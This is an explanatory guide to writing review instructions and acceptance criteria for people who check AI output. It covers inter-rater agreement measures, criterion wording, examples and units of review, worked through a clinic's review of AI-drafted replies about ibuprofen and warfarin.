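# Writing Review Instructions and Acceptance Criteria for Human Reviewers of AI Output

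## What review instructions contain and how reviewer agreement is measured

Review instructions are written directions for what to check in an AI system's output, how to judge it and how to record the result. The central part is the acceptance criteria, which are the properties an output must have or must lack to pass. The writer of the instructions wants different reviewers to reach the same verdict on the same output, and wants that verdict to be right. Agreement is fairly easy to measure, but correctness is harder, and reviewers with a high agreement score can still be wrong.

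### Three jobs for a reviewer

Some reviewers score outputs so that developers can compare models or train them. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 practising US physicians read pairs of answers to clinical questions without knowing which AI system had written which. They marked on a five-point scale which answer was better for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. Researchers use such ratings only in aggregate, so one careless rating does little harm compared with a bias that all the raters share.

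Other reviewers accept or reject a finished piece of work. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI-evaluation organisation METR hired four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source software project. They reviewed 296 code changes written by AI and gave each a verdict of "accept" or "request changes". When they rejected a change, they recorded the main reason (it did not fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor). They also estimated how far each change had got towards being acceptable and how long the review took, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

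The remaining job is to approve actions, such as deleting files, before an AI agent carries them out. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check now makes these decisions by default for many users of the company's coding tool, but people should still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

AI graders, language models that apply a set of criteria in place of a person, already do much of the scoring, and they tend to be lenient. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and checked whether the AI's answer accounted for the missing text. On a sample of 50 answers, four AI graders passed between 66% and 84%, while the stricter of two independent clinicians passed 52%. That clinician passed only 74% of the 31 answers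 that all four graders passed. The sample is small, and the other clinician passed 70%, a rate that only one grader clearly exceeded. Still, a clinic that relied on the graders alone would send out answers that at least one competent doctor would have rejected.

Other comparisons also found differences between automated grading and expert judgment. The AI graders that Feng and colleagues tested generally picked the same best system as the physicians but ranked the rest differently, and pooling the graders did not help. In software, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests, although the agents in that study date from mid-2024 to late 2025. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions in medicine, therefore keeps physicians as the reference. It recommends checking an AI grader against them on each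 criterion separately, because a grader that matches physicians on completeness may not match them on safety.

### The parts of a set of instructions

The example used throughout is a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and writes to a clinic to ask whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. An AI system drafts the answer, and a nurse or pharmacist decides whether it can go out. Clinics already do this work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, published between 2023 and 2025. In the trials in working clinics, clinicians almost always needed to edit the drafts before sending them.

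The right answer is fairly clear. *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, a page from Britain's National Health Service, advises against taking ibuprofen with warfarin unless a doctor has said it is OK, because the combination raises the chance of bleeding. Paracetamol is safe at the lowest dose that controls the pain. The European Society of Cardiology's *Risk of internal bleeding doubles when people on anticoagulants take NSAID painkillers* reports on 51,794 Danish patients who took warfarin or similar drugs after a blood clot. Their risk of an internal bleed was 1.79 times higher while they were taking ibuprofen.

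A full set of instructions for this review has seven parts.

| Part | In the warfarin example |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether the draft can go to the patient as it stands. Read the patient's message and medication list first. |
| Criteria | 1. The draft contains the advice not to take ibuprofen with warfarin unless a doctor has agreed. 2. It gives the reason, a higher chance of bleeding. 3. It offers paracetamol as the alternative. 4. It directs the patient to a pharmacist or doctor for questions. |
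| Scale | Yes or no for each criterion. |
| Examples | Passes criterion 1: "Please don't take ibuprofen unless your doctor has agreed to it." Fails: "Ibuprofen is usually fine for a day or two." |
| Edge cases | If the patient writes that a doctor has already approved ibuprofen, do not decide; pass the message to that doctor. |
| Acceptance rule | Reject if criterion 1 fails, whatever the other answers. Reject if two or more of the others fail. |
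| Record | The verdict, the number of each failed criterion, and the sentence at fault. |

Criterion 1 is a blocker, meaning that an output that fails it is rejected regardless of the other criteria. The four criteria form a checklist because the reviewer answers them one by one.

Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, distinguish the labels a reviewer may assign, such as "yes" and "no", from the guidelines for deciding when each label applies. Thin instructions usually leave out the examples and edge cases that belong in the guidelines. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, list ambiguity, unaddressed boundary cases and a lack of examples among the signs of ill-defined guidelines.

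Some writers deliberately leave out parts of the instructions. METR asked its maintainers to review as they normally would, except that they should ignore missing tests, so most of the criteria were unwritten. That suits a study of what maintainers would do, but it would not suit the clinic, where a patient's safety should not depend on which nurse opens the message.

### False accepts and false rejects

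A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A false accept passes an output that should fail, as when the draft with "usually fine for a day or two" reaches the patient. A false reject fails an output that should pass, as when a clinician rewrites a sound draft by hand while the patient waits. The two errors are seldom equally harmful. In the warfarin case, a false accept can lead to a bleed, while a false reject wastes some minutes. A team that reviews routine marketing copy might consider false rejects worse.

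False rejects are easy to overlook because rejected work disappears from view. To look for them, METR gave its maintainers 47 unlabelled, human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only about 68%. Some of these rejections may not have been mistakes, since the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks and the issues were old. The maintainers also judged the average change to be about 90% of the way to acceptable, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about the last small step, where taste matters most.

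The terms "false accept" and "false reject" both assume that somebody knows the right verdict. In Afrasyab's study, one AI grader made 17 false accepts and 1 false reject in 50 answers when measured against the stricter clinician. The same verdicts counted as 9 false accepts and 2 false rejects when measured against the more lenient clinician. Most organisations have no agreed answer key for the bulk of what they review, but they can get a second reviewer, so they measure agreement between reviewers instead.

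### Percentage agreement and kappa

Suppose that two reviewers, A and B, each judge the same 100 drafted answers.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| A rejects | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of answers on which the two reviewers gave the same verdict. They both accepted 80 of the 100 answers and both rejected 5, so their agreement is 85%. But they could agree often without reading the answers, because A accepts 88% of them and B accepts 87%. If they gave verdicts at random at those rates, they would be expected to both accept 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.6% of the answers and both reject 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.6%, which makes chance agreement about 78%.

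Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the reviewers actually filled:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.31 with unrounded figures. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

Kappa is only 0.31 despite 85% agreement because faults are rare. Most answers are good and both reviewers accept most of them, so these easy cases account for most of the agreement. The hard part of the job is spotting bad answers, and the reviewers did poorly at it. Of the 20 answers that at least one of them rejected, both rejected only 5. A reviewer who accepted everything unread would agree with A on 88 of the 100 answers, more than B did, but kappa would be exactly 0. If half the answers had been faulty, with 43 joint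 accepts, 42 joint rejects and the same 15 splits, agreement would still be 85% but kappa would be 0.70.

Real reviews show the same divergence. The physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues agreed 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the criterion. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements on a scale more than small ones, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the criteria and 0.09 for verifiability. Afrasyab's two independent clinicians also agreed on 74% of answers, yet their kappa was 0.47. One passed about half the answers and the other 70%, so they would have agreed on only 51% by chance. The two studies used different scales, so their kappas are only loosely comparable, but a reader could not have predicted the difference from the percentages.

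Klie and colleagues collect several published thresholds for how high kappa should be. On the best-known scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", while stricter authors require at least 0.8 for labels to be reliable. Klie and colleagues add that these limits are arbitrary and have no theoretical foundation. Feng and colleagues describe their own values, apart from verifiability, as "moderate to high", which is generous by any of these standards.

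Kappa has critics too. Elangovan and colleagues question the need to correct for guessing when reviewers are conscientious and do not guess. They also show that corrected measures become unstable when one verdict is rare. In their toy example of six items with three ratings each, changing a single label lowers percentage agreement from 94% to 89% and Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, from 0.70 to 0.24. The effect is milder for the two reviewers above. If A had accepted one of the five answers that both rejected, agreement would fall from 85% to 84% and kappa from 0.31 to 0.24. The objection has some merit, but it is a better reason to collect more faulty answers than to go back to percentages. It is sensible to report both figures along with the four counts in the table, so that readers can see how few rejections the result is based on.

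Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two reviewers. Fleiss' kappa covers larger groups by averaging agreement over pairs of reviewers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, also works with missing judgements and ordered scales. Experts disagree about when to use Fleiss' kappa, a dispute that using alpha avoids. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends Fleiss' kappa where every reviewer sees every item, but Klie and colleagues call it unsuitable in that case because it assumes that reviewers are drawn at random for each item.

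### When all reviewers agree and all are wrong

Agreement statistics measure the reliability of judgements, which is how consistent they are when different people make them or the same people repeat them. They do not measure validity, which is how well the judgements capture what they are supposed to.

The third criterion in the warfarin checklist is that the draft offers paracetamol as the alternative. An AI system could write, "Take paracetamol instead, two tablets four times a day for as long as it hurts," and five reviewers could all answer yes to every criterion and accept the draft. Their agreement would be perfect, but the NHS warns that taking more than four 500 mg tablets in 24 hours, for longer than a few days, may make a warfarin patient's blood clot more slowly and so create a risk of bleeding. The reviewers would have followed the instructions correctly. More reviewers would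 not catch the error by following the same instructions, because the criterion doesn't mention dose.

Kraus and Kroll recount how a UCLA team sorted television programmes into categories of violence and worked hard to get its coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A stricter definition makes it easier for coders to agree, but it can also make the results differ more from what an ordinary viewer means by violence.

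Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed 1,600 machine-written news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated on the same criteria, using the same instructions. Each panel was internally consistent. For coherence, the reliability of the panel's average score was 0.79 among the experts and 0.83 among the crowdworkers, where 1 is perfect. But the correlation between the two panels was only 0.04. Someone who had hired only the crowdworkers would have seen high reliability and had no sign that the experts' ratings differed.

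The cause remains unknown, because the panels differed in procedure as well as in skill. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second. Narayanan did find a warning sign that is easy to check. The ratings were meant to compare 16 summarising systems, so the scores should depend partly on which system wrote the summary. The system accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers' scores, no more than chance would give. The choice of news article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores. The crowdworkers were therefore reliably measuring something that was of no use for ranking the systems, although this does not prove that the experts were right.

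## Wording a criterion so that reviewers read it the same way

Criterion 1 of the warfarin checklist requires the answer to advise against taking ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed. The clinic could instead have asked its nurses, "Are you happy with this answer?" Nurses can answer yes or no in both cases, but only the first gives them a standard to apply. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call instructions prescriptive when reviewers must apply a stated standard even if they disagree with it, and descriptive when reviewers give their own view. The writer has to choose between the two before wording anything.

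### Prescriptive and descriptive instructions

Descriptive instructions suit a developer who wants to know what people think, such as whether patients find AI-drafted replies cold. The reviewers are then like survey respondents, and the developer needs dozens or even hundreds of them per item to get a representative picture. Prescriptive instructions suit an organisation that has a policy to apply. For example, a social media company moderates posts under its own content rules, and a clinic has to follow its medical guidance even where a nurse would personally be less strict.

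The choice also changes what disagreement means. Under prescriptive instructions, a low kappa is a sign of trouble. If two pharmacists disagree on whether a draft contains the ibuprofen warning, either one of them has made a mistake or the criterion is unclear, and somebody should find out which. A low kappa under descriptive instructions may just mean that opinions differ, as when patients split evenly on whether a reply sounds cold, and the clinic learns something about its patients from that.

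Many instructions mix the two. Röttger and colleagues looked at 11 datasets of hate speech and other abuse and could not clearly assign two of them to either type. In one, the criteria for hate speech included "uses a problematic hashtag", which looks like a rule but leaves each worker to decide which hashtags are problematic. A clinic makes the same mistake if it tells nurses to reject "inappropriate advice".

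To see how much the instructions matter, the researchers had 60 crowdworkers in Britain label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They randomly assigned the workers to three groups of 20.

| Question | Further instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines; set your feelings aside | 93.7% | 0.78 |
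| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The workers in the bottom row had a prescriptive question and a definition, which required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group or its members. They still agreed with each other no more than the workers who reported their feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Presumably they relied on their own sense of "abusive". A clinic that writes "Reject the draft if it could harm the patient" leaves its nurses to rely on their own sense of "harm" in much the same way.

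The study can't show which part of the detailed guidelines raised agreement. The researchers asked only the group with the guidelines to set feelings aside, so that request may also have contributed, although it seems unlikely to explain a rise from 0.15 to 0.78 alone. They also picked posts on which three earlier workers had split two to one. Ordinary material contains more clear cases, on which people often agree with minimal guidance, so a team will probably see a smaller gain on its everyday work.

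The study also does not measure correctness. By majority vote, the earlier workers had labelled 100 of the posts hateful and 100 not hateful. Agreement and kappa together show how a group split its verdicts between the two labels, because chance agreement equals (agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa). Chance agreement was 0.71 for the group with guidelines, so that group used one label about 83% of the time, compared with about 80% for the other two groups. All three groups must therefore have disagreed with the earlier majority in at least three out of ten verdicts, and the study has no answer key to show who was right.

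### Which details help

Longer instructions are not necessarily better. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) tested length separately from content. They asked 354 people in the United States to rate news articles for four types of bias on a six-point scale. For each type, a participant received one of three definitions, in a short or long version. The long versions added explanation and examples of the same idea, but no edge cases or negative examples.

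The choice of definition changed the ratings for all four types. For "linguistic bias", the average rating was 3.77 when the definition was about slanted word choice, 3.40 when it was about grammar that obscures who did what, and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. The length of the definition made a detectable difference only for linguistic bias, and that difference was much smaller (3.50 against 3.24). Agreement among people who had the same definition was poor with both the short and the long versions (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 and 0.40, respectively).

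The two experiments suggest that extra words help when they settle cases on which reviewers would otherwise split, but do little when they only explain the same idea again. This is an inference, because rating whole articles on a six-point scale is harder than labelling a tweet yes or no. It fits another finding from Wessel and colleagues that, for three of the four types of bias, ratings changed more between definitions for articles in the middle of the scale than for clear-cut articles.

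Reviewers are not good at noticing the problem. The participants found all 24 definitions about equally clear, although the definitions led to different ratings. Those who felt confident gave more extreme ratings but did not agree more closely with one another. A writer will therefore learn more by having two reviewers apply a criterion to the same borderline drafts and comparing their answers than by asking reviewers whether the criterion is clear.

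Detailed instructions do not always make reviewers agree. For *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), people split German administrative documents into lists of single facts. The researchers rewrote their detailed guidelines several times and included directions for conditionals and conjunctions, but agreement still varied widely. The evidence is thin because only three documents had two human annotators, but it is a reason not to assume that longer instructions will produce agreement on a hard task.

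Wording can also affect how much reviewers' judgments depend on their backgrounds. Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, had people from four demographic backgrounds mark arguments in the same documents under four different guidelines. The gap between the groups was much wider under some guidelines than under others, and task difficulty did not explain the variation.

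### Common defects in written guidelines

Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, studied the guidelines researchers give people who judge machine-written text. They collected 3,233 papers from three leading language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2022. Of the 677 that involved human evaluation, only 202 (29.84%) released their guidelines. They extracted 227 guidelines, and trained student annotators found at least one defect in 77.09% of them.

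The taxonomy has eight types of defect, including a remainder category. The examples below apply them to the clinic.

| Defect | How it could appear in the warfarin review |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous definition | "Check the draft", with no word on whether tone matters as well as medical content |
| Unclear rating | "Score safety from 1 to 5", with no description of the levels |
| Edge cases | Nothing about a patient whose doctor has already approved ibuprofen |
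| Prior knowledge | "Consider the INR", with no explanation that this is a blood-clotting test |
| Unconscious bias | A heading that calls the text "a draft from our improved assistant" |
| Ethical issues | Patients' names in the material, with no mention of privacy or consent |
| Inflexible instructions | A separate safety score for every sentence, although one sentence may qualify another |
| Others | Instructions that break off before the end |

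Ambiguous definitions and unclear ratings were the most frequent defects. The 77% figure comes from reading the guidelines, and Ruan and colleagues did not measure how many wrong verdicts the defects caused. The figure also covers only published guidelines, and unpublished ones could be better or worse.

Some of this has changed since 2022. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025, and found that reporting has improved. But papers still often omit how researchers trained the annotators and how well the annotators agreed, especially when the task was to evaluate a model.

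Instructions for commercial tasks have had a similar gap. Wu and Quinn (*Confusing the Crowd*, 2017) had an expert check 135 sets of instructions from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Where advice on these points applied, 81% of requesters clearly explained what workers should enter, but 77% did not explain when they would accept or reject the work.

### Repairing a bad criterion

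Suppose the clinic first wrote the criterion as "Safety: rate the answer from 1 to 5." This wording has the two most common defects. First, "safety" could mean that the draft contains no dangerous advice, that it includes the right warning, or that it sounds cautious. Second, the numbers are undefined, so two nurses who notice the same missing warning might give the draft a 2 and a 4.

The first step is to name the property being judged, as in "The draft gives the right advice about taking ibuprofen with warfarin." This tells reviewers not to judge tone or spelling. But it relies on them to know the right advice, and a nurse who wrongly believes a short course is harmless will pass a draft that says so.

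So the writer specifies what evidence shows the property: "The draft contains the advice not to take ibuprofen with warfarin unless a doctor has agreed. Answer yes or no, and copy the sentence into the record." The nurse now reports a fact about the draft, and the acceptance rule determines whether the draft passes. Anyone who checks the review later can use the copied sentence to see what the nurse's answer was based on. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of how people label evaluative language, annotators labelled whole sentences, and the researchers struggled to assess the labels because they didn't know which words the annotators had focused on.

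The clinic also has to decide whether implicit advice counts. "Paracetamol is the safer choice for you" implies that ibuprofen is less safe but doesn't explicitly tell the patient not to take it. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* recommends that guidelines state whether annotators should look for implicit cases, explicit cases or both. The clinic decides that only explicit advice counts, because the patient may otherwise take ibuprofen they have at home. That sentence therefore fails, and so does "Be careful with ibuprofen". A draft that tells the patient never to take ibuprofen passes, even though it leaves out the exception for a doctor's approval.

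The last step is to settle the edge cases that the writer can foresee. One is the patient who writes that a doctor has already approved ibuprofen. Another is a draft that warns against "anti-inflammatory painkillers" without naming ibuprofen, which a patient may not recognise as one. The full criterion now reads:

> The draft contains the advice not to take ibuprofen with warfarin unless a doctor has agreed. Answer yes or no, and copy the sentence into the record. Also answer yes if the draft rules out ibuprofen completely. Answer no if the draft only urges caution, only recommends another painkiller, or warns against a group of painkillers without naming ibuprofen. If the patient writes that a doctor has already approved ibuprofen, do not answer. Pass the message to that doctor.

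This version is far longer than the original, but every line settles a case that two sensible nurses could judge differently. The writer can cut any line that doesn't.

### Precise rules and broad standards

The repaired criterion is a rule. The writer has decided in advance which drafts pass, so the reviewer only has to establish the facts. The clinic could instead have used a standard, such as "The draft recommends nothing that could harm this patient," which states the aim and leaves the reviewer to work out what it requires in each case.

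The writer of a rule does most of the thinking once, while a standard requires every reviewer to do it again for every draft. Rules are therefore worth the effort for questions that come up often, such as whether common painkillers are safe with warfarin, and less so for questions that come up once a year. Writing them well takes a lot of work. Röttger and colleagues point out that the writer needs to know both the subject and the material under review, and that reviewers need training and time to consult long guidelines. They cite Facebook's 300-page guidelines for moderators.

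Rules are weakest on outputs that their writer did not foresee. For example, a draft might read, "Please don't take ibuprofen with warfarin unless your doctor has agreed, because it raises the chance of bleeding. Paracetamol is a good alternative, or naproxen if you need something stronger. Your pharmacist can answer any questions." It meets all four criteria on the clinic's checklist, but naproxen is in the same family of painkillers as ibuprofen and also raises the risk of bleeding. As with the missing paracetamol dose, every nurse who follows the instructions will accept the draft.

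Rules can produce false rejects in the same way. If the patient stopped taking warfarin last year and the draft correctly explains that the old warning no longer applies, the draft still fails criterion 1.

A pharmacist who applied the broad standard would probably judge both drafts correctly, but a new nurse might not know what naproxen is. Agreement tends to fall under a standard because the verdict depends on who is reviewing.

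The clinic could add a rule about naproxen, then one about aspirin, and so on. Röttger and colleagues note that writers can only approach the ideal of covering every possible case, and reviewers have to use their own judgement in the gaps. Adding rules can also make instructions needlessly complex or rigid, which Ruan and colleagues classify as a defect, just like missing edge cases. In their sample, human writers were more likely to neglect edge cases, while guidelines drafted by a language model were more often too rigid.

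A sensible compromise is to write rules for the faults the clinic expects and add one standard for everything else: "If the draft meets every criterion but you think it could harm the patient, do not accept it. Copy the sentence that worries you and send the draft to the pharmacist." The nurse can then act on a doubt about naproxen without having to decide whether it is dangerous. Some sound drafts will wait for a pharmacist, so the added standard suits work in which accepting a bad draft is worse than delaying a good one.

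### What reviewers learn from examples

Guides to writing online tasks commonly recommend including examples, and Wu and Quinn tested this and six other recommendations. They wrote eight versions of one task, in which workers extracted information from a picture. One version broke all seven recommendations, and each of the others followed just one. Fifteen workers completed each version.

No version was significantly more accurate than the one that broke every recommendation. The version with examples was 20 percentage points more accurate, but with so few workers, a difference had to reach 32 points to be significant. It was significantly more accurate than one other version, by 40 points. The examples probably helped because many workers in this task forgot to shorten a web address, and the examples showed a shortened one. So examples probably help most when they show a requirement that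 people would otherwise miss, though this study is too small to establish that.

The version that explained how the requester would accept or reject work was 199 words long, while the others averaged about 91. Far fewer of the workers who looked at it took the job, and its accuracy was almost the same as that of the version with no good advice. A nurse reviewing a draft cannot turn it down because the instructions are long, but may well skim them.

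Examples can also teach people things the writer never intended. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 benchmarks for which crowdworkers had written questions from instructions. On average, about 73% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions shared one dominant pattern, such as opening with "How long", and about 61% of the questions the workers wrote had the same pattern.

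The benchmarks alone can't prove that the examples caused this, so the researchers also asked 10 graduate students to write questions with and without examples. In questions about the duration of events, "how long" appeared 68% of the time with examples and 38% without. For a task about identifying whom a text refers to, "What is the name" appeared in 32% of questions with examples and 8% without. More examples did not necessarily help. In several benchmarks whose instructions contained relatively many examples, the dominant pattern was even more common in the workers' questions than in the instructions.

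The order of the instructions can have a similar effect. Bach Hansen and Søgaard (2021), in *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, analysed conversations in which people booked cinema tickets. Speakers mentioned the film before the city in 75% of conversations when the guidelines listed the film first, and in 57% when the guidelines listed the city first.

People in both studies were writing, so the results apply most directly to reviewers who rewrite drafts. If a clinic shows its nurses one example reply, all their corrected replies may start to resemble it. The results are weaker evidence about accept-or-reject decisions.

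In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (2010), Le, Edmonds and colleagues had 255 workers judge whether search results from an online shop matched the customer's query. Each worker started with 20 training items, with feedback on mistakes, and saw more training items during the job. About 83% of the results in the real material were "not matching", and the researchers varied that share in the training items from 8% to 84% across five groups.

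The workers learned the proportions of matching and non-matching results in their training examples. Those who had trained mostly on matching results correctly labelled 70% of the "not matching" results, while those whose training resembled the real mix correctly labelled 83%. But when the researchers took a majority vote, the most balanced training set gave the best accuracy, 87.67%, against 85% for the set closest to the real mix. The gap is small, and each condition ran only once. Labelling everything "not matching" would have scored 82.67%, more than the average worker achieved in any group, so a worker who had only learned the usual answer would have looked competent.

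A clinic whose drafts are mostly good runs the opposite risk. If nearly all the examples in its instructions pass, nurses may learn to expect a pass and miss the rare bad draft. It is safer to show roughly equal numbers of passes and failures, to place them close to the boundary and to vary their wording. For criterion 1, the earlier failing example, "Ibuprofen is usually fine for a day or two", is too easy to teach much. A better set would be:

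| Sentence in the draft | Answer | Point of the example |
|---|---|---|
| "Ibuprofen and warfarin don't mix, so leave it alone until you've spoken to your doctor." | Yes | The wording need not match the criterion |
| "You should not take ibuprofen while you are on warfarin." | Yes | A complete ban passes |
| "Be careful with ibuprofen, because it can interact with warfarin." | No | Urging caution is not enough |
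| "Paracetamol is the safer painkiller for you." | No | Implied advice does not count |

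## Choosing what is judged at once and on what scale

Under the repaired criterion 1, nurses answer yes or no about the whole draft. The clinic could instead have them judge every sentence, give a score from 1 to 5, or compare two drafts and pick the safer one. The experiments suggest that the best choice depends on the criterion.

### Units and response formats

The unit is the piece of output that a reviewer judges at once. If the unit is the whole answer, a nurse has to weigh the good and bad parts of the draft against each other. A sentence is easier to check against a reference, but the nurse makes more decisions and still has to read the rest of the draft to understand each sentence. The unit can also be a single claim, which is smaller still. The sentence "Take paracetamol instead, two tablets four times a day" contains one claim about which drug to take and another about the dose.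 Reviewers can also search the text for errors and mark them, without being given units.

The response format is the kind of answer the reviewer gives. A yes or no needs one clear boundary between passing and failing. A scale with several points records degrees, but it needs a description of each point. A comparison of two outputs needs no boundary because the reviewer only decides which is better, but it can't show whether either is good enough. For example, if a patient shouldn't take ibuprofen, a draft that allows it "for a day or two" is better than one that allows it for a month, but neither draft should be sent to the patient.

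Another choice is whether reviewers give one overall verdict (holistic judgement) or a separate verdict on each criterion (analytic judgement). In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored Russian translations of English texts separately for accuracy and fluency. The human translation scored 80.8 for accuracy and 87.1 for fluency, while the best machine translation scored 83.7 and 84.1. Both average about 83.9, so a single score could have hidden these differences.

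### Whole answers and single sentences in clinical review

The closest experiment to the clinic's problem is *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It used 100 questions that real patients had sent to a health app. Each question had three answers, one by a physician and one each by the language models GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The researchers hired six physicians and assigned three to each of the 300 answers.

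The physicians reviewed answers in two ways, by rating the whole answer and by rating up to six randomly chosen sentences, one at a time, with the full answer in view. With both methods, they judged whether the text was correct, whether it was relevant to the question, and whether it communicated risks. The order of the two methods alternated.

| Criterion | Agreement on whole answers (kappa) | Agreement on sentences (kappa, scored two ways) |
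|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

The sentence column has two figures because the researchers analysed those ratings both on a three-point scale and as a single pass or fail for the whole answer. An answer passed on correctness only if it had no incorrect sentences, but it passed on either of the other criteria if at least one sentence met it.

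Bologna and colleagues suggest that correctness suits small units because reviewers need little context to judge it. A physician can check "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin" against a reference. Relevance builds up over several sentences. "Warfarin slows blood clotting" doesn't answer the patient's question, but it may explain the warning that follows. Risks are even harder to judge sentence by sentence, because the reviewer has to notice when a warning is missing. The study did not test this hypothesis directly, although some of the physicians also said that sentences were tricky to judge where context mattered.

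The researchers suggest trying risk checklists for such omissions. The clinic's criterion 1 already works this way, since it names the warning the nurse should look for.

The physicians used a five-point scale, but the researchers merged "agree" with "partially agree" and "disagree" with "partially disagree" before calculating agreement. Two physicians who differed only in how strongly they agreed therefore counted as giving the same answer. Merging points this way usually raises agreement, so the reported figures don't show how well a five-point scale would work.

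The study also used Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible answers. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it does not fall when faults are rare, as they were here. With sentence review, the average correctness score was between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1 for all three sources of answers. The high agreement on correctness is therefore weak evidence that the physicians would catch the same bad sentences.

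The unit of review also changed the scores. Physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when reviewed whole but 0.99 when reviewed by sentence. These answers were shorter than the models' answers, and the researchers suspect that reviewers of whole answers mistook length for quality. Those reviewers may instead have marked short answers down for omissions, which a review of single sentences would miss. The study can't establish which explanation is right. Sentence review is fairer if length misled the reviewers, but it hides any real omissions.

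Sentence review took 460 seconds per answer, against 239 for reviewing the answer as a whole. The physicians found its instructions harder to follow and were no more confident in their ratings. When scores were recalculated from random subsets of the ratings, scores from three sentences correlated strongly with scores from six (above 0.8). Judging three sentences would take about as long as judging the whole answer.

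That saving is useful for comparing AI systems, where errors in single scores tend to average out, but it would be dangerous in the clinic. If one of the six sentences in a draft is harmful, a nurse who checks three at random will miss it half the time.

The study used only six freelance physicians, and the questions covered only primary care. When the physicians rated six answers again at the end of the study, they matched their own earlier correctness ratings 97% of the time for whole answers and 86% for sentences. Agreement between physicians was instead higher for sentences, but six answers are too few to draw a conclusion from this difference.

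### Clause-by-clause review of summaries

Bologna and colleagues built on *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), which tested having reviewers judge long summaries in small units. Reviewers judged whether 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles were faithful to the original text. Some rated each summary as a whole, while others answered yes or no for each clause. In the second method, a summary's score was the percentage of clauses they judged faithful.

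Three reviewers judged each summary. On a 100-point scale, the typical spread (standard deviation) between their scores fell from 18.5 points to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles. When the researchers stopped the summarising models from copying long phrases from the articles, the spread fell less, from 11.7 to 9.3.

Some of the improvement comes from the finer scale. Reviewers rated each article summary as a whole on a five-point scale, so moving one step changed the score by 25 points out of 100. When a 20-clause summary is judged clause by clause, changing one answer moves the score by only 5 points. The finer scale can't explain the result for the stories, where the whole-summary ratings already ran from 1 to 100. But those ratings came from an earlier project, so both the reviewers and the method differed. Averaging many small judgements also cancels out some of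 the errors in them.

Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order, so clause-by-clause review mostly made the scores more precise. When Krishna and colleagues used only half the clauses, the ranking of summaries stayed similar, but the spread between reviewers grew by 30% to 40%. They warn that partial review may miss problems in summaries with very few errors.

Reviewers who judged small units still needed to read the source. Highlighting the passages most relevant to each clause did not make them more accurate or consistently faster, and most of those interviewed thought they had to read the whole document first. Likewise, a nurse who judges single claims still needs the patient's full message and medication list.

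*LongEval* tested only faithfulness, which is close to correctness, so it agrees with *CQA-EVAL* where the two overlap. It also gave every clause equal weight, which means a draft with nineteen harmless clauses and one that recommends ibuprofen would score 95%.

### Marking errors

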